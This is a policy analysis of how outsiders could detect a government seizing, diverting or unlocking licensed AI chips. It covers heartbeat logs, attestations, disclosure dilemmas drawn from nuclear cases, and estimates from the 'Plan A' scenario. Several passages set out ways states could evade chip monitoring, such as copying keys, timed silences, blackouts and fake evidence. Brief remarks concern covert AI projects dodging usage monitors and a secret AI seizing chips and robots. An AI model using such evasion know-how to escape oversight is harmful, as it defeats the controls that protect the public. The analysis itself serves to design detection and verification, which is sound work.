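Keyholders could test most of these stories by choosing 20 of a site's 50,000 chips at random and requesting a fresh attestation from each. If the government had opened or removed 10,000 chips, and those could no longer sign, about four of the 20 would fail. Ordinary breakdowns, at the rates given earlier, would account for fewer than one. The test would almost certainly miss a case where only 20 of the site's chips were in a secret laboratory, and it would detect nothing if engineers had copied the chips' private keys.

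Verification also needs the government's consent. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states have no reliable way to learn in detail what another state is computing unless that state cooperates. After a seizure, a refusal to cooperate may be the best evidence outsiders get.

### The missing chips problem

Some governed chips will be lost in warehouse fires, shipping accidents and ordinary thefts. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government exploits this by letting some of its chips "go missing" and sending them to a secret data center. A government could also claim that chips were lost in transit, and so cannot show which firmware they run, when it has kept them on an older version with looser rules.

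A government can pass off diverted chips as lost only if chips go missing often enough for a few more to seem normal. Suppose a country honestly loses 5,000 chips a year, in five shipments of 1,000, and that the losses are unrelated. If its government diverts two more shipments a year, the total rises to about seven. Chance alone would produce seven or more lost shipments in about one year in four, so that total would be very weak evidence of diversion. After five years, the government would have 10,000 chips, though the first of them would be getting old.

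Better tracking would weaken the excuse. If honest losses fell to one shipment every two years, two losses in the same year would happen by chance in only about one year in eleven. Aarne and Petrie likewise expect that cutting the normal loss rate would solve much of the problem.

Their other remedy is for keyholders to refuse licenses to the missing chips in a way that other states can verify. An owner who has truly lost the chips gives up nothing, and rivals no longer have to worry that someone is using them. But this works only if the lock still holds. A government that had already learned to unlock its sample chips could report others missing and use those chips without licenses.

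### Why the first to know may stay silent

Private companies have reasons to wait before making the evidence public. A keyholder may not want to accuse a state of seizing chips that could have gone offline because of a broken cable. The chips' manufacturer might lose a large customer by speaking up, and a data-center operator might be under orders from soldiers occupying its building.

States often want to reveal that another state has broken the rules, but fear exposing how their intelligence agencies found out. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied this problem in nuclear cases in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. With AI chips, publishing an intercepted call between two engineers might convince people that a government was unlocking them. But the engineers would then stop using that phone, and the agency that intercepted the call might never learn how many chips they had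 unlocked.

Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, say that a state faces a disclosure dilemma only if it gains something by exposing a violation and others can use the information to change their behavior in ways that harm it. During the wars in Yugoslavia, for example, Germany released drone photographs of mass graves, and Serbian leaders had the graves destroyed to scatter the evidence. Leaving out the sensitive details does little to solve the dilemma, because governments have reasons to lie and a claim without details is harder to believe.

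Disclosing intelligence can make it harder to collect more, even when the disclosure succeeds. In 1962, the United States published its photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which rallied support for President Kennedy. *Secrets in Global Governance* cites a March 1963 memo in which the head of the CIA concluded that the disclosures had impaired American intelligence collection. In 1978, American officials had clear signs that Pakistan had misled them about its nuclear weapons program. They recognized that publicity would help other countries act against it, but kept the information to themselves.

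A state might also stay silent because it fears that others will copy the violation. In Carnegie and Carson's *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, a well-informed state conceals a violation if two things are true: publicity would not make the violator back down, and other states would respond by breaking the rules themselves. They compared this prediction with how the United States handled 13 secret nuclear programs:

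| | Violator likely to back down | Violator unlikely to back down |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk that others follow** | Disclosed: Algeria, Libya | Disclosed: Brazil, Argentina |
| **High risk that others follow** | Disclosed: North Korea, Taiwan, South Korea, Iraq after 1990 | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Iraq before 1990 |

Henry Kissinger, then the US national security adviser, wrote of Israel's program in 1969 that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself".

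All 13 cases fit the prediction, but Carnegie and Carson classified the cases themselves. They also count a private warning to another government as disclosure, so the public was told in fewer than the eight cases they classify as disclosed.

The same reasoning could apply to chips. Suppose a keyholder state discovers that a rival has already unlocked 10,000 chips. Refusing licenses would no longer help, and announcing the discovery might lead three other members to start unlocking their own. The state would be most tempted to keep quiet just as the delay window closed. If other members came to expect such silence, they could no longer treat the lack of an announcement as evidence that no one had unlocked chips.

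### Syria, Iran and Ukraine

These dates show how long governments have kept such information private:

| Case | Other governments knew | Public account | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's reactor | By April 2007 | April 24, 2008 | The IAEA agreed in May 2011 |
| Iran's Fordow enrichment site | Years before the announcement | September 25, 2009 | Inspectors arrived on October 26, 31 days later |
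| Russia's plan to invade Ukraine | By the fall of 2021 | December 3, 2021 | Russia invaded on February 24, 2022, 83 days later |

The National Interest's *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* says Meir Dagan, head of Israel's Mossad, briefed the US national security adviser in April 2007. An American official quoted in Mother Jones' *Operation Orchard* (2008) said new information had made the evidence conclusive that spring. Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor on September 6. The US government waited 231 days before the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) called the building a covert nuclear reactor and said North Korea had helped with Syria's program.

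The administration said it had delayed disclosure because it feared that Syria might retaliate against Israel and start a wider war, rather than citing the need to protect sources, the New York Times reporter Sanger (2008) wrote in *White House Had Extensive Discussions with Israel Before Airstrike on Syrian Reactor*. Officials told The Washington Times for *Nuclear disclosure* (2008) that the administration ended its silence because of pressure from Congress and rising tension in the region. Congressional aides suspected that it had kept quiet to protect nuclear talks with North Korea from critics. Governments that discovered a chip seizure could have just as many reasons to wait, and better ways of hiding sources would remove only one of them.

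Even the delayed evidence did not end the dispute. Syria's president said the building was "a military site under construction", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Some outside experts had also doubted the story before the disclosure, including Joseph Cirincione, a specialist in nuclear proliferation, who told a reporter that Syria lacked the means for a weapons program. Commentary's *Fool Me Once* reports that he later admitted the mistake. The IAEA did not endorse the American and Israeli view until nearly four years after the bombing, according to *Syria's Nuclear Transgressions* (Hibbs, 2011).

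Confirmation came much faster at Fordow, an enrichment plant Iran was building under a mountain near Qom. American officials said they had followed the project for years. On September 21, 2009, Iran told the IAEA about the site, probably because it had learned that foreign agencies had found it. The leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced the discovery four days later, when keeping it secret no longer had much value. Iran then let inspectors in, which a government unlocking chips would be unlikely to do.

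Before Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States published much more intelligence than usual. The Cipher Brief's *The US is Engaging in a Strategy to Share Intelligence on Russia* dates the first detailed account to December 3, 2021, when The Washington Post quoted an unnamed official on Russian plans for an offensive as soon as early 2022. The warning was correct and came 83 days before the invasion, but American officials struggled to convince several allies and Ukraine's president.

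The American disclosures did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Jones (2026), in *Out of the Shadows*, credits American intelligence sharing with helping to reassure NATO allies, but stresses that public disclosure has limited power to deter. Each disclosure also told Russia which people or organizations the United States was watching. On the day of the invasion, CNAS's *Was the US Gamble on Releasing Ukraine Intelligence Worth it?* (2022) argued that the disclosures had largely defeated Russia's attempts to disguise its actions. That was an early judgment, and nobody can know how the world would have reacted without the disclosures.

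For governed chips, the Ukrainian case suggests publishing evidence early, before the government can establish its own account. Another War on the Rocks article makes this argument about Russia, warning that establishing the facts afterward is much harder. A government that planned ahead could still announce two weeks of maintenance the day before its soldiers arrived.

### The cost of a false accusation

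On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs. The United States and its allies invaded the next month. In 2004, the American-led team that searched Iraq reported finding no stockpiles of such weapons. An important claim about mobile biological laboratories had come mainly from one Iraqi defector, who later admitted to lying.

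That mistake about Iraq hurt American credibility for decades. In February 2022, reporters brought it up when they asked American officials to prove their claims about Russia, although this time the officials were right.

A record of false claims can make other states much less likely to believe an accuser. Suppose they initially see a 5 percent chance that a certain government is unlocking chips, and they expect the accuser to speak up 80 percent of the time if the charge is true. If they think the accuser would make the same charge only 2 percent of the time when it was false, the accusation raises their estimate to 68 percent. If a past mistake has led them to put that rate at 20 percent, the accusation raises their estimate to only 17 percent.

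These figures are invented, but they show how one false accusation could make the next true one useless. They also suggest that keyholders should at first announce only what they know, such as that a site has stopped reporting, and wait for more evidence before calling it a seizure.

An international body can help with both secrecy and credibility. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, observes that intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while international inspectors have the legitimacy to visit sites and confirm or disprove an allegation. This requires agencies to share what they know, which is controversial.

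Carnegie and Carson propose that such bodies take a state's raw evidence in confidence, check it, and publish only the conclusion. After the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted rules of this kind, the United States shared intelligence that helped prosecutors indict Slobodan Milošević. A chip agency could do the same, but states could still choose which evidence to hand over, and could use the agency against rivals while protecting their friends. Checking the evidence also takes time, and a 30-day delay window would leave little of it.

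### How quickly government takeovers became public

Governments have sometimes taken control of companies without soldiers or much secrecy. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister used a Cold War law to gain the power to block or reverse decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. The ministry announced the order 12 days later. By then, an Amsterdam court had suspended the chief executive, and China had stopped Nexperia from exporting its Chinese-made products. The minister suspended the order on November 19.

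The people most affected therefore knew almost at once, and the Chinese government was able to respond eight days before the public heard anything. The announcement would have left 18 days of a 30-day delay window. The ministry announced the order itself, so nobody had to judge whether it existed.

The Nexperia case was also unusually hard to keep quiet, because the company's owner was a listed company that had to inform its shareholders and the dispute was already in court. A state-owned data center would have no foreign owner to complain. The Dutch order left Nexperia's staff and machines in place, so it doesn't show how soon the public would learn about soldiers removing chips.

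### Courts, legislatures and the press at home

Foreign governments can act on a private warning without publishing it, for example by preparing sanctions or telling their keyholders to stop signing. People inside the country usually need public evidence, and these people matter most if a leader wants the chips to seize power at home. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military comes to depend largely on AI, whoever controls the AI will in effect control the country. Foreign governments might see such a takeover as an internal matter, or even welcome it.

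Legislators who learn of a seizure in a secret briefing may be unable to tell voters, or even most of their colleagues. When the United States disclosed the Syrian reactor, the chair of the House Intelligence Committee said he had spent eight months pressing the administration to inform the full membership, according to FAS's *April 2008 Intelligence News* (2008).

Courts need a plaintiff, evidence that a judge can consider, and time. On April 8, 1952, President Harry Truman announced in a broadcast that the government was seizing most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A federal judge ruled against the seizure 21 days later, but the government kept the mills during its appeal. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on June 2, 55 days after the announcement. The public knew about the seizure from the first day and the government obeyed the court, but the final ruling would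 still have come 25 days after a 30-day delay window ended.

### Blackouts and fabricated evidence

A government can also cut off the people who would spread the news. Shortly after midnight on January 28, 2011, during mass protests, Egypt's authorities made nearly all of the country's internet providers disconnect. Companies abroad that monitor internet traffic reported the blackout within hours, because the loss of so many networks was visible worldwide. Most Egyptians were offline for about five days.

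Foreigners would easily notice a national blackout, but it could still hide a seizure, as a regional power cut could, because the seized site would be one of many that had gone silent. People inside the country, who might have stopped the takeover, would know the least about what was happening.

The government could also do the reverse, leaving its data centers connected and cutting off everyone else. Heartbeats would then arrive on time, but the staff would have no way to report what was happening. In Egypt, a provider that served the stock exchange similarly stayed online about three days longer than most. A keyholder should therefore treat a general blackout as a reason to check sites that seem normal.

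Fabricated evidence could cause confusion even without a blackout. Making convincing fake photographs, videos and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026) warns that widely available AI now lets any dishonest source produce them, and that methods of avoiding detection are improving along with the detectors. A government that had seized chips could release a fake video of technicians working as usual, or dismiss a real video of soldiers as fake. A rival could also invent a seizure as an excuse to leave the agreement.

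Mulligan, a former CIA officer, concludes that sources with a long record of reliability will become more valuable. Such sources help an intelligence agency more than they help a newspaper that has received one anonymous video. Signed messages from the chips are more useful to people without trusted sources, because anyone with the right public key can check them. Forging one would require the chip's private key, even if the forger had AI that could make convincing fake images.

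### A public log of heartbeats

Keyholders could make every heartbeat public automatically, so that they never have to decide whether to publish one. The web already has a similar system. Browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm that a website is genuine. In 2011, an intruder at the Dutch authority DigiNotar issued false certificates, including one for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. About seven weeks passed before the public learned of the Google certificate.

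Google engineers responded with certificate transparency, a system of public logs. Operators can add certificates to these logs but cannot secretly remove them. Chrome and other major browsers now reject publicly issued certificates without proof that they were logged. In 2015, Google used the logs to discover that the security company Symantec had issued certificates for Google's web address without permission.

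A heartbeat log could work like this:

1. Each chip signs a daily heartbeat that includes the keyholders' random number for that morning.
2. The log returns a signed receipt promising to add the heartbeat within a set time, such as 24 hours.
3. The log combines all its entries into one short code, called a root hash, and signs it. Changing or removing any old entry would change the code.
4. Independent watchers in several countries compare the codes they receive. If the log has shown different histories to different people, the codes will not match.
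5. The watchers check the entries against a register of chips and publish a list of those that have not reported.

Checking the log would require little data. One site with 50,000 chips would add 18.25 million heartbeats a year, but proving that the log contained a particular one would take only 25 short codes, or 800 bytes in all. 25 codes are enough because the log pairs up entries, then pairs up the results, and 25 rounds of this reduce 18.25 million entries to one.

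The log would also avoid the disclosure dilemma. The government would already know that its chips sent heartbeats, so publishing a gap in them would not expose a secret source. A keyholder state that feared others would copy the violation could not hide the gap. If publication took one day instead of five, the notice time in the open seizure described earlier would fall from 14 days to 10.

Certificate transparency is an imperfect model, though, because its watchers look for certificates that should not exist, whereas a heartbeat log has to reveal missing messages. The log can therefore be no more reliable than the register of chips and the schedule for their reports. It would also need to give honest owners receipts for their heartbeats. If a log operator discarded a site's heartbeats to make its government look guilty, the owner could then publish the receipts to prove that the log was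 at fault.

Companies and armies might object that the log would show rivals how many chips they have and when they are adding more. Publishing one summary per site would reveal less, but it would also hide the loss of a few chips. A public log would have shown everyone that a site had stopped reporting, but not why, so the government could still have blamed a cyberattack.

### Treating silence as a violation

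States could deal with cover stories by agreeing in advance that unexplained silence counts as a violation, whatever its cause. Aarne and Petrie describe agreements in which states expect retaliation if they fail to prove they are following the rules, even without proof that they broke them. This requires a register of which state controls which chips.

Nuclear inspection already has a weaker version of this rule. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the agency's board may report a state if inspectors cannot verify that it has not diverted material, without having to show that it has. But the board decides each case separately, and it took 454 days to report its 2025 finding against Iran.

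A rule for chips could give a government a fixed deadline, for example 72 hours after the first missed heartbeat, to restore the heartbeats, deliver fresh attestations by hand or admit inspectors. If it did none of these, the site would be in violation and keyholders would stop its licenses. In the open seizure described earlier, outsiders see the first sign on day 2, so the violation would be official and public on day 5 instead of day 14. That would leave 25 days of a 30-day window instead of 16. Day 5 would still be two days too late for a 3-day window, and the deadline would make no difference to a concealed attempt in which the chips kept reporting.

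The main objection is that the rule would punish honest owners. In the earlier example of 1,000 sites, about 100 sites a year would face the deadline because of three-day failures. Even if 95 of them met it, five honest sites would violate the rule every year. With one real seizure every ten years, the rule would produce 50 wrongful findings for each correct one, which would make automatic sanctions indefensible.

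The penalty could be much milder at first. Stopping the licenses has almost no effect on an owner during a power cut, because the chips are already off. It would disrupt the owner more during a network failure, when the chips could still work, but someone can most easily carry attestations out of the building then. Keyholders could restore the licenses as soon as the site passed a check and could compensate the owner for lost computing time. Sanctions could wait until a government had also refused an inspection.

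These replies are weaker for a country at war. Its enemy could cut a data center's cables and then call the loss of contact a violation, and the country could lose the use of its remaining chips when it needed them most. The exception for bombed sites would be harder to abuse if it covered only damage that outsiders could confirm from satellite images.

With a fixed deadline, a government would also know exactly how long it could keep a site silent. It could disconnect the site for 71 hours, restore the heartbeats for one hour, and disconnect it again. Limiting each site's total silence to, say, 100 hours every three months would prevent this, but countries with unreliable electricity would reach the limit more often. They would probably ask for a higher limit or for help paying for backup power and satellite links.

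## Detection times in five worked cases

A missed heartbeat is weak evidence that a government has seized a data center, and a satellite image of soldiers on a nearby road may not be much stronger. Together they can be strong evidence, but they can mislead if both have the same innocent cause. A government that knows what outsiders are watching can also try to cut off several signals at once.

### Adding up the evidence

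Bayes' rule gives a way to combine signals. Start with the odds of a seizure, then multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each new piece of evidence:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is after a seizure than without one. In an illustrative case, outsiders start with odds of 1 to 1,000 that soldiers have taken over a site during a diplomatic crisis. They judge that a missed heartbeat is 50 times more likely after a seizure, and that images of troops at the gate are 100 times more likely.

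| Evidence so far | Odds of a seizure | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Missed heartbeat | 1 to 20 | 4.8% |
| Missed heartbeat and troops | 5 to 1 | 83% |

Whether 4.8 percent is enough to act on depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If missing a real seizure would do 50 times as much harm as withholding licenses from an innocent site, keyholders should withhold licenses once the probability passes 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. But if sanctioning an innocent country would do as much harm as missing a seizure, governments should not impose sanctions until the probability is above 50 percent.

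The starting odds are easy to get wrong because in the earlier false-alarm calculation, which allowed for three-day failures, about one alarm in 1,000 also came from a real seizure. Each of those alarms followed three days of silence, so that figure already accounts for the missed heartbeats. For someone who starts from it, only the troops are new evidence, and they raise the probability to 9 percent instead of 83.

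Multiplying the ratios also assumes that a site going silent and troops appearing there have no innocent cause in common. A flood, for example, could cut off a site's power and bring in soldiers to help. If troops are only 10 times as likely to appear at a silent site that has been seized as at one that hasn't, the final odds of a seizure are 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent.

### When one blackout silences every signal

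In another illustrative case, three independent signals have 30, 20 and 10 percent chances of revealing an attempt within the delay window. The chance that all three fail to reveal it is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 50.4 percent, so the chance that at least one reveals it is 49.6 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that a single blackout blocks all three signals, the chance of detection halves to 24.8 percent.

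A fourth signal with a 20 percent chance of success would help by very different amounts, depending on whether it survived the blackout:

| Signals | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Three signals, all exposed to the blackout | 24.8% |
| A fourth signal, also exposed | 29.8% |
| A fourth signal that survives | 39.8% |

The surviving signal adds three times as much. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods improves the chance of finding hidden chips, but seemingly different methods may depend on the same thing. Heartbeats, location checks, camera feeds and foreign-owned power meters could all send their data out of a building through one cable. A foreign company's satellite does not need that cable, but the company may answer to a government that wants the pictures kept private.

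A blackout is also a warning sign, so 24.8 percent is too low for a site that goes offline while its neighbors stay online. The figure fits a blackout that outsiders would attribute to a storm or a regional power failure.

### Five attempts compared

In all five cases below, a government wants 10,000 working chips without the keyholders' consent. The day counts are illustrative and run from the start of the attempt. The rows describe attempts that outsiders eventually notice, but some kinds of attempt would usually go unnoticed.

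| Case | Likely first sign | Confirmed | Public | 3-day window | 30-day window | 180-day window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open seizure of a known site | Missed heartbeats or troops, day 2 | Day 9 | Day 14 | 11 days too late | 16 days left | 166 days left |
| Quiet unlocking while renewals continue | Insider's report, day 60 | Day 80 | Day 90 | 87 days too late | 60 days too late | 90 days left |
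| Diversion to a hidden site | Missed heartbeats, day 3 | Day 120 | Day 130 | 127 days too late | 100 days too late | 50 days left |
| Coerced keyholders | Missing public statement, day 4 | Day 34 | Day 39 | 36 days too late | 9 days too late | 141 days left |
| A flaw that frees many chips at once | Failed attestations, last day of the window | 2 days later | 3 days later | 3 days too late | 3 days too late | 3 days too late |

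The open seizure has the most room for error. With a 30-day window, confirmation could take 23 days instead of 7 and the news would still come out in time, on the last day. A government that blamed a cyberattack for two weeks and then argued over who could visit might use up most of that time.

In the quiet case, engineers have copied the private keys of the chips they open, so heartbeats and renewal requests keep arriving. The case assumes that an insider reports the work on day 60, which is optimistic. The earlier example of unlocking involved 230 people, and even at the highest of Grimes's three leak rates, there is less than a 3 percent chance that any of them would expose the work within 180 days. Those rates may be too low, but quite possibly nobody outside would ever notice.

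The result changes if the engineers cannot copy the keys, because the chips they open then stop reporting. Fifty teams would cause 500 chips a day to stop reporting, while ordinary faults at a site this size might cut off fewer than 30. Keyholders would probably notice within days, and the timetable would be much closer to that of an open seizure. For quiet unlocking, protecting the keys may therefore matter more than adding another way to monitor the building.

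Diversion produces an early sign that is hard to interpret. An alarm goes off after the chips miss three heartbeats, but the government says they burned in a warehouse fire. If the government has already learned to unlock them, outsiders have to show that the chips still exist and are running somewhere.

Smuggling of ordinary AI chips suggests that detection could take much longer than 120 days. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting pointed to nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled computing capacity was still publicly undocumented when the estimate was made in April 2026.

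The public traces often come from paperwork. In *Covert Compute*, a report for the research organization C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify likely routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi also examined the ownership of a $4.6 billion chip importer already under American scrutiny. Another kind of clue appears even later, because it can exist only after the chips have been used. According to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026), researchers found "fingerprints" of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese AI models.

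Governed chips would be noticed missing sooner than smuggled chips, which send no heartbeats, but the building they were taken to would be no easier to find. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop and deploy ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation, which might shorten the wait for confirmation.

### Coerced signatures and sudden flaws

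When keyholders sign under threat, heartbeats still arrive on time. An on-time heartbeat is equally likely whether they signed freely or under threat, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of them changes the odds that the keyholders were coerced. To detect coercion, outsiders have to watch the keyholders instead of the chips.

Missing warrant canaries could provide the first sign. Suppose each keyholder innocently misses one weekly statement in 50, and a coerced keyholder has a 50 percent chance of managing to stop publishing. One missing statement is then 25 times as likely under coercion, which raises the probability of coercion to 2.4 percent if the starting odds were 1 to 1,000. If two keyholders miss the same week and their misses are independent, the ratio is 25 × 25, or 625, and the probability reaches 38 percent. A public holiday that both observe would make the second missing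 statement much less informative.

The table allows 30 days to confirm the coercion. Riseup took about three months to confirm that secret warrants were behind its lapsed canary. At that pace, publication would come around day 99, still within a 180-day window. But the 3-day column is the most realistic here, because a license signed under threat works as soon as someone loads it.

A longer window helps in every case except the software flaw. The government spends most of the window looking for the flaw on a few chips in a laboratory, where outsiders cannot see the work. It then alters the firmware on all 10,000 chips in one day. The next daily attestations show the change, experts confirm it in two days, and the news becomes public a day later. The warning comes 3 days too late whether the whole attempt took 3 days or 180.

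Hourly attestations would shorten that delay by less than a day. An earlier warning would have to come from the laboratory, or from someone else finding the same flaw and getting it fixed before the government used it. The case also assumes that altered chips cannot fake their attestations. If they can, the first sign may be the chips' electricity use or the finished AI.

### Half a million hidden chips in AI 2040

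The most detailed public attempt to model a hidden site is much larger than these cases. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and four coauthors, is the main part of AI 2040, a scenario released in July 2026. It describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Each country would help trace existing chips, move them to data centers that the other could inspect, and control where new ones went. The plan does not rely on several keyholders signing licenses.

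Alexander (2026) writes in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips are in data centers too large to hide, and that records from chip designers and manufacturers could help find most of the rest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing a podcast about the plan, write that about 99 percent of AI computing is in large data centers that countries could declare. The scenario's detection problem concerns the computing outside those data centers.

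Accounts of the project's analysis give several figures for how much a country could hide. The table compares them with the scenario's world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029.

| What the figure describes | H100-equivalents | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Secret project assumed in one branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% |
| Median estimate, before allowing for detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% |
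| 80 percent range for a Chinese diversion effort | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% |
| Chips left untraced, according to Alexander | 3 million | 1.5% |

The 80 percent range comes from the project's supplement on covert AI, which a commenter quotes under *Additional Research for Plan A*. It assumes that both sides are competent and that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. The range covers what China could obtain "without the US getting unambiguous evidence of violation", which allows for a case in which American officials have plenty of suspicious signs but can't confirm what they mean.

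An assumption of 500,000 hidden chips is plausible, since Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled into China through 2025 was already higher. But many smuggled chips may be in ordinary commercial data centers, which inspectors could find more easily than a secret military site. A single site with all 500,000 chips would draw about 500 megawatts before cooling, far above the level at which satellites become useful for detection. If the chips were split evenly among 50 sites, each site would draw about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might manage to hide sites of that size.

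More sites also mean more chances of a mistake. If each of the 50 had an independent 5 percent chance a year of being found (an invented rate), outsiders would have a 92 percent chance of finding at least one within a year, but only a 19 percent chance within 30 days. Finding one site would account for only 2 percent of the missing chips, though it would make the government's other explanations much harder to believe.

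### What the 10 percent estimate means

In the comments under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply from the project's side estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a secret effort reaches "TED-AI" undetected before 2040. The term means roughly AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all mental work. According to the reply, such an effort would struggle to stay hidden and would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the agreement. It would also have trouble using the best legal AI systems for its research, because monitors would watch how people used them.

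The 90 percent estimate includes cases where a secret project stays hidden for eleven years but fails to build the AI, so the chance of detection may be below 90 percent. Even if detection accounted for the full 90 percent, and the chance of finding a still-hidden project stayed constant from 2029 to 2040, outsiders would have only about a 2 percent chance of finding it in its first 30 days and a 10 percent chance in its first 180.

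Detection this slow can be enough in the scenario because the project would take so long to succeed. Alexander reports that a country hiding 1.5 percent of the chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The delay window in the five cases above ends much earlier, when enough chips first run freely. If the government had only a small share of the world's computing power, other states might still have years to respond after that. In the scenario, 10,000 chips would be 0.005 percent of the total.

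The same reply gives a roughly 50 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or badly weaken by the time such a project could succeed. On these estimates, the agreement is much more likely to break down openly than a secret project is to succeed. Detection would also be less useful after a collapse, since there would be no agreement left to enforce.

### Where critics disagree

Some critics think the project gives too much weight to secret sites. One commenter on AI Futures Project's announcement guessed that spies would have a better than 70 percent chance of uncovering a secret project in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. The commenter also believed that most hidden chips would break after about five years and that replacements would be hard to get. A government that expected other countries to bomb its secret site might not try to build one. This argument is stronger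 over ten years than over 180 days, because few chips would wear out within 180 days.

Another participant answered that fear of AI does not remove the incentive to cheat. If two countries thought AI was very dangerous, they would agree on a lower limit, and each could still gain an advantage by secretly going a little above it.

Other critics think the figures understate what secret projects could do. Researchers might find a way to build very capable AI on modest hardware, and then a few thousand hidden chips could matter as much as half a million do in the scenario. The project's answer is to slow the development of new algorithms and let progress come mainly from adding chips, since a secret site can get ideas more easily than hardware. Alexander concedes that once ordinary university hardware is enough to train dangerous AI, agreements between countries that do not trust each other become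 impossible.

How much a hidden stock matters also depends on what everyone else has. A defender of the plan argued that 100,000 secret chips would bring little advantage in a world full of legal ones, but might bring a large one if other countries had destroyed theirs. The commenter who expected spies to succeed thought plentiful legal chips and robots were a danger, because a government with a small but smarter secret AI could quickly put those chips and robots to work for it.

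Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air, and each side knows that the other can see this. In a comment under the essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the essayist told someone from the project that detecting a dangerous advance in AI would be more like relying on a panel of quarrelsome experts to decide whether anyone had launched missiles. The same objection applies to confirming that governed chips have been seized or unlocked, though a signed heartbeat log could at least narrow the disagreement to why a site had gone silent.

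*Additional Research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remained very uncertain, and that more work could significantly improve the analysis. These caveats suggest treating the project's 10 percent estimate as an informed guess.

### Whether AI will help more with hiding or finding

All these timetables could change as AI improves. It might help engineers find flaws in chips and governments prepare convincing cover stories, but it could also search satellite images and trade records for signs of an attempt. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models a similar contest over secret nuclear weapons programs.

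Their model gives each side a score. P measures how well new technology helps a state build a bomb in secret, and D measures how well the rest of the world can detect it. P starts at 20 and D at 50. The chance of detecting an attempt is:

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e<sup>0.4 × (P − D)</sup>)

The 0.1 is the minimum chance of detection, no matter how good concealment becomes. An earlier formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make detection more likely as concealment improved, but the published results fit the version above.

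Allison and Herzog assume that concealment improves smoothly, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI for commercial reasons, and that detection improves in jumps, usually after a crisis. In the ordinary case, D rises by 5 points in year 3 and by 4 in year 7. In a "moonshot", it rises by 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6, and detectors also get better at telling real signs from false ones.

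The assumed average rate is one secret attempt every 20 years. In some runs, attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection. The table gives the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

| Early doubling time of P | Ordinary upgrades | Moonshot | Ordinary upgrades, more attempts | Moonshot, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
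| 25 months | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| 7 months | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

An expected 1.44 undetected attempts means a 76 percent chance of at least one. If AI improves that quickly, even the moonshot has little effect unless it also discourages states from trying. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then gain more from export controls, limits on access to AI models, or reducing states' reasons to want a bomb.

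Under the formula, the chance of detection drops sharply as P overtakes D, from 89 percent when P is 5 points behind to 21 percent when it is 5 points ahead. With ordinary upgrades, P overtakes D after 6.3 years in the slowest case, 4.4 in the middle one and 1.1 in the fastest. From then on the model produces about 0.045 undetected attempts a year, so nearly all of the differences in the second column come from when P overtakes D.

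These numbers are assumptions, and Allison and Herzog describe the model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. One of their robustness checks also looks wrong. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the risk in the fastest cases, but by their formula, the share of attempts that escape detection would fall only from 90 to 85 percent, cutting the risk by about 6 percent.

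The argument about pace probably applies to governed chips better than the numbers do. If an AI system finds a new way to unlock a chip, that method could be useful the same day, while an international body might need years to agree on a new alarm rule. Allison and Herzog found that bringing a detection upgrade forward by two years can reduce risk more than doubling its size would. Another reason to act early with chips is that tamper sensors and secure key storage are hard to add once the hardware is in another country's data centers.

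Making material for a bomb usually requires large plants or produces detectable emissions, and inspectors have concentrated on that stage for decades. Unlocking chips is more like the final assembly of a weapon, which Allison and Herzog say can happen in small laboratories. Their model also caps P because a state still needs time and materials to build a bomb, however good its software is. That cap makes sense for engineers opening chips one at a time, but much less sense for a flaw that can unlock 10,000 in a day.

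Unlike uranium, governed chips can report their own status. A good system of heartbeats and attestations could give detection a large lead from the start if a government seized the chips openly, but not if it coerced the keyholders.

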